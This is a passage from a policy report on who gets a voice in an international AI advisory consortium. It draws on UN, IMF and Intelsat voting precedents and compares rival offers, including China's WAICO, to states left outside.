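Non-state groups had more room at the Global Dialogue than at most intergovernmental meetings. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations, while EJIL: Talk! puts attendance above 4,200. In a letter that June, published by the United Nations (2026), the co-chairs counted 366 offers to help lead the thematic sessions, from almost 200 people and organisations. One government and one non-state representative were to co-chair each session, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Ordinary citizens could not attend in a purely personal capacity, as eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes.

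Cost seems to have shaped who was heard. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Writing is much cheaper than flying to Geneva. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complained afterwards that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented there, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly with each other.

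The April letter had asked for at least half of the time in each session to go to non-state participants, matching their share of votes at the ILO. It also asked for a civil-society liaison to the co-chairs, help with travel and visas, protection from reprisals, and published reports on how the organisers had dealt with each contribution. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from a coalition of Southern groups, added that the final summary should record disagreements as well as agreements. These demands concern a non-binding meeting, and its summary carries less political weight because governments do not negotiate the text, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out.

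The Forum and the Global South Alliance, a network of 26 organisations, issued a joint statement, published by the African technology policy group CIPESA (2026). They called for a binding treaty on transnational companies, richer countries' help in building AI in the South, and a global moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as social scoring and remote biometric recognition. They also wanted a "CERN for AI", a network of public research centres around a central hub. This is the closest of their demands to a shared advisor. They asked for it to be open to researchers from developing countries but did not specify who would govern the hub.

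The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) goes further towards control by calling for funds for regional testing centres, led by institutions and civil society groups in developing countries. These centres could examine AI systems before anyone uses them in welfare, health or policing. The paper also calls for developers to publish failure rates by language and gender. Similar tests could show a non-member where an advisor was least reliable.

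Some of these groups question whether more access to AI is good. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for treating limited access as a deficit to overcome, and note that the Dialogue largely left out war and domestic surveillance. Delegates who shared their view would probably press the consortium to refuse to answer questions about tracking dissidents. Many governments, including some in the Global South, would rather not propose that rule.

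### Secret questions

Private citizens would already work inside an advisor that handles military plans and trade strategy, which weakens the objection members would raise to admitting activists. As an invented example, if 100 engineers and officials can see members' questions and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Adding ten equally discreet people raises it to 42%, but adding ten campaigners with a 5% chance each raises it to 64%. The case for excluding campaigners depends on how much more likely they are to leak, which nobody could know in advance.

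One answer would be to give delegates security clearance. Germany's G10 Commission, whose members need not sit in parliament, meets in secret and can stop the intelligence services from tapping someone's phone. But it oversees only one government. If a consortium's founders issued the clearances, they could deny them to their sharpest critics. Clearance would also deepen the accountability problem, because delegates could not tell the people they represent what they had seen or why they had voted as they did.

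Giving non-state delegates a say only over standing rules, as on a parity board, avoids most of these problems. But the delegates would have to trust someone else to report whether staff followed the rules. The inspector suggested earlier for observers could do this, leaving the delegates free to speak in public.

Citizens' assemblies are particularly well suited to deciding one of these rules, the one that defines harm to outsiders and sets the guardrail's threshold for it. Both are value judgements that require no secret information and little technical knowledge, though participants would need experts to explain the likely effects. An assembly drawn from member and non-member states could propose the threshold, and the council could be allowed to reject it only by a two-thirds vote with published reasons. Without this requirement, the founders could ignore the proposal and keep their own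 threshold.

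## Why founding members' shares are hard to change

Founders who give outsiders no votes at the start could promise to add some once the advisor works. Outsiders would have reason to distrust that promise, because in most international bodies members must consent to any change that would reduce their own power.

The share of votes a member needs to block a change depends on the majority required. If a change needs a fraction *T* of the votes, a member with a share *s* can block it alone when *s* > 1 − *T*. That means more than a third of the votes under a two-thirds rule, and just over 15% under an 85% rule. A strict rule protects small members from being outvoted, but it also lets one large member keep the share it started with.

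### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise war. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States have permanent seats and a veto each, and the General Assembly elects ten other states for two-year terms. Enlarging the Council means amending the UN Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly must vote for the amendment, and two-thirds of all member states (now 129 of 193) must then ratify it. All five permanent members must be among them, so any one of them can block an enlargement by not ratifying it.

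States have enlarged the UN Security Council once. Decolonisation had more than doubled UN membership by 1963, but the Council still had 11 seats. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats. Among the permanent members, only China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five ratified the amendment anyway, and it took effect on 31 August 1965. They were competing for the friendship of the new states, and they gave up little because they remained the only members with a veto.

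The Council has had 15 seats ever since. In November 2024 Singapore's delegate noted that 61 UN members, most of them small, had never served on it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Expresses Dismay at Security Council Failure to Maintain Peace*. Formal negotiations on reform began in 2009. On 28 July 2026 the Assembly carried them over to its next session after 17 rounds without a result, according to Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests*. That session opened in September, and states are still restating their positions.

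The veto makes the UN Security Council hard to change, but so does disagreement among states about whom to add. Britain has supported a Council of around 25 members, with permanent representation for India, Germany, Japan, Brazil and Africa, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Hears Renewed Appeals for Substantive Security Council Reform*. The African states want two permanent seats with a veto. A group that includes Italy, Pakistan, Canada and Türkiye wants 27 members and no new permanent ones, according to the Free Press Journal's *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*. Pakistan repeated its objection to new permanent members in a General Assembly debate on 26 October, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026).

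Nobody knows whether the UN Security Council's five permanent members would ratify an enlargement today, because the other 188 UN member states have not agreed on a proposal. Until they do, the permanent members can support reform in public at little risk. States outside an AI consortium could divide in the same way. If the founders offered two more seats, India and Nigeria might each want one, Pakistan might oppose India's, and Chad might prefer rotating seats.

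### The IMF's quotas

An IMF member's quota determines how much money it must contribute and nearly all of its votes. The rest are basic votes, which are equal for every member. Changing quotas requires 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5% and is the only member that can block a change alone. No member's quota can change without its consent, but its share of the total falls if other quotas grow faster.

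In 2008 the members agreed on a formula to guide quotas, which Forethought sets out in its overview of voting rules:

(0.50*Y* + 0.30*O* + 0.15*V* + 0.05*R*)ᵏ, with *k* = 0.95

*Y* is a member's share of world output, with a 60% weight on output at market exchange rates and 40% on output at rates adjusted for price levels. *O* is its share of cross-border payments and receipts, *V* its share of the variability in receipts and capital flows, and *R* its share of official reserves. The exponent slightly reduces the largest members' results, and the IMF rescales the results to add up to 100%. Members use them as a starting point for negotiation, so actual quotas can stay far from them for years. The formula shares below are approximate and based on the IMF's estimates from the early 2020s.

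| Member | Actual quota share | Share under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | about 15% |
| Japan | 6.5% | about 5% |
| China | 6.4% | about 14% |
| India | 2.8% | about 3% |

Applying the formula in full would more than double China's share and end the American veto. Because basic votes make up 5.5% of the total, a quota share of 15% gives about 14% of the votes, and the United States needs a quota share of roughly 15.8% to stay above the blocking level. India would gain very little, and some of the poorest members could lose, so reform plans usually include special protection for them.

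IMF members last agreed to change their shares in December 2010, when they decided to double total quotas and raise China's share from 4% to 6.4%. They hoped to finish by October 2012. The American share fell by only a fraction of a point, so the United States kept its veto. The increases depended on an amendment to the IMF's founding articles, which needed 85% of the votes. By early 2015 members with more than three-quarters of the votes had accepted the amendment, but they could not reach 85% without the United States. Congress approved the reform in December 2015, and it took effect the next month, five years after the agreement.

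The next review was due to end that same December. It missed the deadline, as the IMF's *Report of the Executive Board to the Board of Governors on Progress* records, and closed in 2020 without an increase.

In December 2023 the members agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which left each member's share unchanged. Janet Yellen, then the US treasury secretary, had proposed an equal proportional increase. According to *IMFC Chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2023* (2023), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the IMF and World Bank critically, the United States made any shift of shares conditional on China "respecting the roles and norms of the IMF". Other members also have shares to protect. The Brazilian report *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) attributes the lack of progress to the stronger countries' refusal to accept smaller shares, and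 gives the example of Japan, whose share is slightly larger than China's.

Even the uniform quota increase stalled. Members were supposed to consent by November 2024, but the IMF has repeatedly extended the deadline. In April 2026 its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was still hoping the US Congress would approve the increase, Fitzgerald reports in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans* (2026). The deadline was then 15 May, and in May the IMF published another *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

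The next review, the seventeenth, is meant to deal with relative shares. In 2023 the members asked the IMF's board to develop possible approaches by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project complained in *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025) that the task had slipped to April 2026 and shrunk to writing "principles to guide future discussions". Ministers endorsed those principles on schedule. According to the IMF (2026), the principles call for gradual reform, protection for the poorest members and no excessive change in any one review. China's central bank governor demanded firm deadlines at the IMF's October meeting in Bangkok, according to *Прагът от 15 процента*, a commentary on the Bulgarian site Pogled.info, which is a weak source. The IMF's articles require a review at least every five years, which puts the next deadline in December 2028, but they do not require a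 review to change anything.

One reform did go through quickly. In 2024 the IMF added a 25th seat to its executive board, for sub-Saharan Africa. The new director casts the votes of the countries that elect him or her, so no other member lost any. Like the Security Council's enlargement in 1965, the change added seats without changing who could block decisions. A consortium's outsiders could likewise expect to gain seats sooner than votes.

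The World Bank reviews its shareholdings about every five years. In 2010 it moved 3.13 percentage points of the votes in its main lending arm to developing and transition countries. In 2018 China's share rose again as part of a deal to raise new capital, while the American share barely changed, at just under 16%. A review in 2020 left the shares unchanged. The United States has kept its veto over amendments partly because members raised the required majority from 80% to 85% in 1989, as the American share was falling.

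### How Intelsat changed its shares

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states founded in 1964, replaced its founding terms within nine years. Members' votes followed their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with about 60%, helped by a rule that counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam. Other founders had some protection because important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite, that 12.5% fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not stop it.

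As more states joined, the founders' shares fell in proportion, but the agreement limited all newcomers together to 17%. This kept the United States just above half, so dilution alone would never have ended American control.

The agreement was explicitly interim. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the promise of a later, definitive agreement was largely a concession to the Europeans. Both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to bargain again later. The United States accepted because it cared most about speed and early decisions, above all which type of satellite to build. Its negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

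The interim agreement required Intelsat's governing committee to report on the alternatives and the American government to convene a conference. It also required the new terms to open membership to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, give all parties a part in setting policy, and safeguard existing investments. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973.

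These agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and let members build separate regional systems under certain conditions. Investment shares now followed actual use, and Intelsat recalculated them every year. Members paid in more capital when their shares rose and got some back when their shares fell. The American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s as other countries used the satellites more. Nobody had to vote for each reduction, and the United States received money for the share it gave up.

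The interim agreement stayed in force until the new one replaced it, so the United States could have dragged out the talks, but it had reasons not to. It had wanted early control in order to achieve global coverage, and the consortium had done that by 1969. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations and send their calls through the system, and the Europeans were developing their own satellites.

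### Five years after AGI, or 2045

Forethought's draft treaty copies this approach. Its founding terms are interim, and "definitive arrangements will be made" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The clause has several weaknesses when applied to an advisor.

The arrival of AGI, which would trigger an early end to the founding terms, may never occur. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks. An advisory AI might explain these tasks well but would not do them, so members could argue that it was not AGI. If that argument succeeded, the founding terms would last until 2045. If there is doubt, an expert committee decides whether AGI has arrived, but the draft does not specify who appoints the committee. The United States could appoint it with its 52% of the votes, unless the appointment counted as a major decision.

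The clause also lacks the details that helped Intelsat. The draft does not specify who must convene the talks, whether non-members may attend, what the new terms must contain or how many votes they need. If the two-thirds rule for amending the treaty applied, the United States could block any proposal alone. If two-thirds of the founders had to agree, as in Forethought's summary, the eight other founders could also block one by voting together. Nothing in the draft ends the interim terms if the talks fail, so the members who benefit from them could keep them by waiting.

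The largest difference from Intelsat is timing. The Europeans postponed the bargaining because they expected to be stronger later, but non-members of a consortium would probably be weaker, because the members would have had years of better advice on trade, weapons and industry. Forethought acknowledges in its study of Intelsat that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing.

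How small a share the United States would accept depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the project is worth 100 and the United States receives 52 under the interim terms. If those terms continue whenever talks fail, it has no reason to accept less than 52. If the terms instead expire and the project ends unless members agree on new ones, the United States would compare any offer with what it could get by going alone. Early on, when it still needs Dutch chipmaking machines and its partners' money, that might be 30, so it could accept 40. If the advisor later helped American companies make the machines themselves, going alone might be worth 70, and the United States could leave even if its partners offered it the old terms.

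Members could also ask the advisor how to negotiate. It could estimate which concessions each state would accept and how long each could hold out. An outsider without access would bargain against governments that had this information, and one with access would depend on members to maintain it during the talks.

The founders may be somewhat willing to renegotiate. If the advisor made everyone much richer, they could satisfy outsiders with a small part of the gains, and Forethought makes a similar argument about agreements on AGI in general. But founders could offer that part as money and keep the votes. The smaller founders would also have some leverage over the United States, because they would have kill switches and, under Forethought's plan, each would keep part of the encrypted model, which nobody could decrypt without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. This leverage would help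 Canada or Japan more than Chad, and it would last only until the United States could train a replacement.

### Remedies against entrenchment

Automatic recalculation worked at Intelsat because shares changed with use, without anyone's consent. A consortium could do the same by letting new shares take effect unless members voted to stop them. The choice of measure would matter just as much. If votes followed the number of questions asked, members could gain votes by asking pointless ones, and the heaviest users would set the rules for everyone else. Allocating votes by compute would favour the United States, and allocating them by economic output would favour the fastest-growing economies. Using population would give Nigeria more votes over time but Barbados very few. Founders are most likely to agree on a fair measure before anyone can tell who will gain from it.

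Expiry dates work only if the members who benefit cannot extend them. The IMF's repeated extensions did no harm, since they kept an agreed increase alive, but they show that a deadline has little force when the body that set it can move it. A treaty could avoid this by specifying what happens when the date passes. Unless members had agreed on something else, votes on the advisor's refusal rules might then have to meet thresholds for both the number of states in favor and the population they represent, as in the EU. The founders would have to dislike this default enough to negotiate, but not enough to leave.

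Review conferences have a poor record when the same members can veto the outcome. The UN Charter provided for the Assembly to consider a general review after ten years. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold one, but it has never done so. Any change would also have needed ratification by all five permanent members.

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention called for a conference on the seabed mining system 15 years after commercial mining began. If that conference could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the states could adopt amendments, which would bind every party once three-quarters had ratified them. The 1994 Agreement removed this provision, which suggests that the states with most to lose took it seriously.

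The majority required for amendments has to be set with members' shares in mind, because a member with a large enough share can block any change. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% and could block amendments under any ordinary threshold. Even with a 40% cap like Intelsat's, it could still block them under a two-thirds rule. Intelsat's permanent agreements solved this by letting amendments pass with either two-thirds of the states holding two-thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states regardless of investment. Under the 85% rule, nine states in a consortium of ten could overrule the other one. A state that hosted the machines might still ignore the result, which is a reason to put them in several countries before the first amendment is due.

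Shares could also change when the consortium raises new money. The World Bank shifted shares when it wanted more capital, and Forethought expects equity to be sold in stages to pay for successive training runs. The consortium could recalculate votes at each stage, while the founders still need other states' contributions. This would mainly help states that could pay, so poorer states would gain only if the treaty tied each new round of funding to a wider vote on the refusal rules.

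### What founders get from fixed shares

Entrenchment is also meant to encourage founders to invest. They would spend billions before they knew whether the advisor would work, while latecomers could join after the risk had passed. If newcomers could then outvote them, the founders might invest less or build separate systems. Fixed shares reassure founders that they will keep control if the project succeeds. The great powers sought similar protection in 1945 through the Security Council veto. When smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show them that rejecting the veto would destroy the Charter.

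A consortium could protect founders' money without giving them permanent control. Intelsat's new terms protected existing investments while cutting the American vote. A consortium could similarly guarantee founders repayment, a return and continued access to the advisor, and fix their voting shares only until they had recovered what they spent. Some founders would refuse because they would be joining mainly for control, but outsiders would then at least know how far to trust the promise of later reform.

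Outsiders might want some rules to be hard to change too. After a bad harvest, members might try to loosen a rule that bars the advisor from helping with food export bans. The treaty could let a simple majority of states tighten such rules but require 85% of states to loosen them. In a group of ten, any two importing states could then stop a rule from being loosened, whatever the founders' shares. But it would also be hard to correct a badly written rule, such as one that stopped the advisor from answering a relief agency's questions about moving grain during a famine.

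## Rival blocs that court states left outside

Outsiders who doubt that a consortium's founders would ever give up votes could turn to a competing organisation. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation serves badly can exit, by leaving or buying elsewhere, or use voice, by complaining and pressing for change. His "voice" is broader than the sense used so far in this report, a recognised part in decisions, because it includes any customer's complaint.

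He thought that a believable threat to leave makes complaints more effective, but that actual departures can weaken them. Nigeria's railway performed badly in the 1960s even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, sent their goods by road instead. The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers felt little pressure from the customers who left or those who stayed.

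States outside a consortium can refuse its offers and join a competitor or create one. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane (2014) called this last option competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new body to contest the rules of an existing one. China did something similar in development finance. While the US Congress was holding up reform of the IMF's quotas, China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016. Britain, France and Germany joined despite American objections.

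### The organisation founded in Shanghai

China has now created a similar alternative in AI. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Vladimir Putin endorsed it in February 2026, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), the organisation is to promote cooperation on AI and keep its development beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as China's answer to "the call of the Global South".

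Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table adds them to the regional figures from a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The regional figures total 28, so the table assumes that China is the 29th signatory.

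| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13, including China | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | 10 | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | 4 |

By 12 August, China's foreign minister was citing 38 founders, one more than the table lists. The foreign ministry still gave 38 on 9 November, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), so recruitment seems to have paused after the summer. No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed. Many governments attended the July conference without joining. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations were there, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

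The fullest account of the agreement is Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"), a comment piece in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the text that Russia's foreign ministry published. Sytnik sits on an expert council that advises Russia on BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, but she both supports and criticises the agreement. Any state may join. The organisation has a permanent council and secretariat, and each member has one vote on the council. Members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. The organisation may deal only with civilian uses of AI.

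If all 38 founders take their seats, a decision without consensus will need 26 votes, and any 13 members can block it. The 13 African signatories could stop a Chinese proposal if they voted together. Togo would have the same voting power as China, with a Banzhaf index of about 2.6% each, but it would have almost no say under Forethought's plan.

China has other means of influence. The organisation's headquarters are in Shanghai, and China's government, as depositary, receives the other states' ratifications. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and staff the secretariat, but the agreement does not require rotation among regions. It also provides no permanent panel of independent experts, although the organisation is meant to help align technical standards. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration.

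The organisation's money comes from annual contributions and income from joint projects. With the council's approval, it may also take donations from states, companies and individuals. Sytnik notes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share, requires no public register of donations and has no procedure for conflicts of interest. A single government could therefore fund most of the work without holding an extra vote, much as donors steer other international bodies through earmarked gifts.

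The date the agreement takes effect is less clear. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, as Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reports, making China the first state to ratify. Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to the decree. Neither Klerk.ru nor Sytnik gives the number of ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. Sytnik adds that many founders have not finished ratifying.

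Members have started to meet anyway. The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing. An Iranian official also asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and condemned the use of AI in war, though military AI is outside the organisation's remit. The request for access suggests that Iran had not gained much by signing the agreement.

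### Four ways into an institution

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan for the new organisation with 14 other AI governance instruments, from UNESCO's recommendation to the EU's AI Act. They classified each by its entry gate, the condition a state must meet to get in. They also scored how strongly each instrument stresses certain principles, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of those scores:

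orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2 to +3. Guey and colleagues name four gates, but their results include a fifth label, "club".

| Entry gate | Instruments | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI, G7 Hiroshima Process, Council of Europe convention, network of AI safety institutes | −1.5 to −1 |
| Capability | OECD AI Principles | −1 |
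| Region | EU AI Act, Southeast Asian (ASEAN) guide, African Union strategy | −2 to +1.5 |
| Open to all states | WAICO, China's 2023 AI initiative, UNESCO recommendation, UN Panel and Dialogue | 0 to +2 |
| Club | Bletchley and Seoul declarations, BRICS statement | −1 to +2 |

The eight Western-led instruments average about −1.2, and the other seven about +1.1. WAICO scored +2. Guey and colleagues conclude that, among standing bodies, only WAICO would combine membership open to every state, no test of values and an agenda built around development. The only instrument close to it was China's own 2023 initiative, which is a declaration. They read this as the start of a second pole in AI governance, and think WAICO would work best as a caucus where developing countries agree on positions to take elsewhere.

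The gap Guey and colleagues found is smaller than it sounds. An instrument that fully stressed all five principles would score +1, because three principles raise the score and two lower it. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every state and gives development the highest rating, also scored +1. China's initiative scored only half a point more, a difference of one step on one principle. Guey and colleagues did not test whether other people would give the same scores, and they admit that reasonable readers could differ. Development also raises the index directly, so bodies that put development first score higher partly because of how the index is built.

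Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the team scored the organisation on what Chinese officials had announced. They still gave it one point out of five for formal machinery, the joint lowest score. Their draft dates from June, before the agreement was signed. According to Sytnik, the agreement provides most of what was missing, including a secretariat, voting rules and a source of funding, though much of this may exist only on paper.

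Guey and colleagues predicted that the members would be mostly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that entry would carry no political condition, and that membership would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI. Judging by the signing, all three predictions look right so far. Brazil and Serbia belong to both organisations, but the United States, Japan and the other rich members of the Partnership stayed out. The predictions were fairly safe, however, because Russia had already endorsed the plan and Western governments had shown little interest.

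Some entry conditions are much harder for outsiders to meet than others. A government can change its policies to meet a test of values, though a dictator may not want to. Forethought's plan mainly requires capability, a condition Chad could not meet whatever policies it adopted. Chad could join an organisation open to all, but the only one on offer does not own an AI system.

### What the competing offers contain

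The American offer is mostly commercial, and buyers get no part in setting the programme's rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete AI packages for export, including chips, data storage, cloud services, models, security and applications for fields such as health and farming. The government can support these packages with loans, guarantees and technical assistance. The order's stated aims include American leadership and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

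The United States also leads Pax Silica, an AI supply chain coalition that selects partners partly for what they can supply. Its partners include Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Partners may gain investment and some influence over supply chains, but the coalition does not share control of a model.

Europe offers both technology and rules. In its digital strategy of June 2025, the European Commission promised partner countries public and private investment that could include computing centres for AI, secure networks and cybersecurity. The AI Act sets rules for foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, but their governments have no vote on it. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, offers more of a voice, because countries that join its convention on AI meet to review how it works. In the preamble, the Council of Europe (2024) recognised the value of extending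 cooperation to states that share its values. A state outside the Council that did not help draft the convention can join only by invitation, with the unanimous consent of the convention's existing parties.

India has concentrated on software that other governments can reuse. In 2023, as chair of the G20, it opened a global repository of digital public infrastructure, shared systems for tasks such as payments and identification, and pledged an initial $25 million to help developing countries use these systems. Its 2026 AI summit produced a voluntary charter. India also hosted the BRICS summit in September 2026, where members agreed on a training platform, a network of business incubators, an innovation fund and a store of research. Sytnik notes that the BRICS declaration welcomed the conference in Shanghai but did not mention the new organisation, even though seven of the eleven BRICS members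 had signed its agreement.

Among the Gulf states, the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion in November 2025 for AI projects in African countries. A state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi has also published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its Falcon models, so other governments can run their own copies. Saudi Arabia has relied more on direct agreements with American companies to build its own AI infrastructure.

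China's pledge to developing countries is the most varied. It has promised 5,000 training places, centres for applying AI in partnership with regional organisations, and a weather warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. If China divided the training places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get about 37, which could make a difference to a small ministry. MAZU is the closest thing to an advisor in any of these packages, since it warns governments of danger and leaves them to decide what to do.

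| Offer | Tools | Training | Place in setting rules | Control of a frontier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and WAICO | Weather warnings, joint projects | 5,000 places | One vote per member, including on shared standards | None |
| United States | Chips, cloud services, models and applications | Technical assistance | None in the export programme | None |
| EU and Council of Europe | Computing centres, networks, security | Some, within projects | A vote for parties to the convention | None |
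| India | Reusable public software | Through BRICS | Non-binding texts | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Funding for African projects, downloadable models | Some, within projects | None | None |

None of these offers includes joint control of a frontier system. A downloadable model comes closest, because a government that runs its own copy can decide which requests the copy refuses. But that government has no say over how others use their copies, and a rice importer needs that say.

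The equal votes in Shanghai are also weak evidence of how China would run a shared advisor. China is the largest shareholder in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has about 26% of the votes and can block any decision that needs 75%. The Shanghai body, where China accepted a single vote, coordinates standards and training. If its members owned a machine worth billions of dollars, I expect China would ask for a voting rule more like the bank's.

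### Bargaining power for states in between

Non-aligned states, those that avoid committing themselves to either great power, may get better terms when both powers want them, as in an auction with two bidders. If the United States values a country's sites and minerals at 10 and nobody else wants them, it has to offer only slightly more than the country would gain by staying out. If China values them at 6, the United States has to offer more than 6. A small country worth 0.5 to one side and 0.3 to the other would get just over 0.3.

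Rivalry therefore helps most the states that would have had some leverage anyway. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the Shanghai agreement in July. It has the most powerful supercomputer in its region and plans a data-centre complex of up to 1 gigawatt, according to Profit.kz's *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*. Its AI minister said that states now compete for a part in shaping international rules as well as for talent, data and computing power.

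The evidence from development lending partly supports the optimists. Competition seems to have won borrowers easier terms much more clearly than it won them votes. The economist Diego Hernandez (2017) studied 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans where China gave more aid. China's creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank may also have helped to bring about the IMF's long-delayed quota reform, which Congress approved nine months after Britain announced that it would join the bank. But the US administration had been asking Congress to act for years, and China's quota share has not risen since.

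The Jakarta Post reports that Elina Noor, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told a forum in Jakarta that Southeast Asian countries should have "the ability to say no", even over a community's data. The region can use refusal as leverage because it attracts data centres from several major powers. Refusing is easy if another supplier is waiting, but much harder if the country has already trained its civil servants on one company's system.

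The best argument on the other side is that rivalry replaces one dependence with another, because switching suppliers is costly. In the auction, the United States won the country by offering slightly more than 6. If changing suppliers later costs the country 4, China's offer of 6 is then worth only 2 to it, and the United States could cut the benefits almost to 2 before the country would gain by leaving. The American export order treats reliance on adversaries' AI as the problem and American AI as the replacement. According to Sytnik, China also spreads its own standards through contracts and aid, which can make it harder to buy elsewhere later. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without formal authority.

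A state could more easily escape dependence on either side if it could keep both suppliers. The Shanghai agreement allows that, but the United States may not. Sytnik reports a draft American warning that partners which also join the competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. The warning is only a draft, and Kazakhstan has broken no rule. Other governments have been more cautious than Kazakhstan. Bangladesh chose to be an observer in the Chinese organisation, and Singapore was still considering its invitation.

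Russia also has commercial motives, which complicate the idea of a common front against Western dominance. A deputy prime minister told Interfax, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*, that membership would help Russia promote its AI products abroad. A country that joined to depend less on American suppliers could therefore have two more suppliers seeking its business.

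Rivalry already shows some signs of splitting outsiders. By Sytnik's count, four BRICS members did not sign, namely India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, although Profit.kz lists Egypt as a signatory. India sees itself as a representative of the Global South and has kept its distance from an institution that China started. Sytnik thinks India might join if members proved to have real influence, and that the question could come up when China chairs BRICS in 2027. The split is far from complete, since the Group of 77 and China still issues joint statements at the UN.

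Competition between blocs could still hurt the states that neither one courts. Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railway could neglect its service partly because its most demanding customers had switched to trucks instead of complaining. India, Brazil and Indonesia have the most to offer a consortium and could press hardest for terms that covered everyone. If one bloc satisfied them separately, the states left outside would lose their strongest advocates. The founders of an American-led project might even be relieved if their loudest critics joined a rival bloc based in Shanghai.

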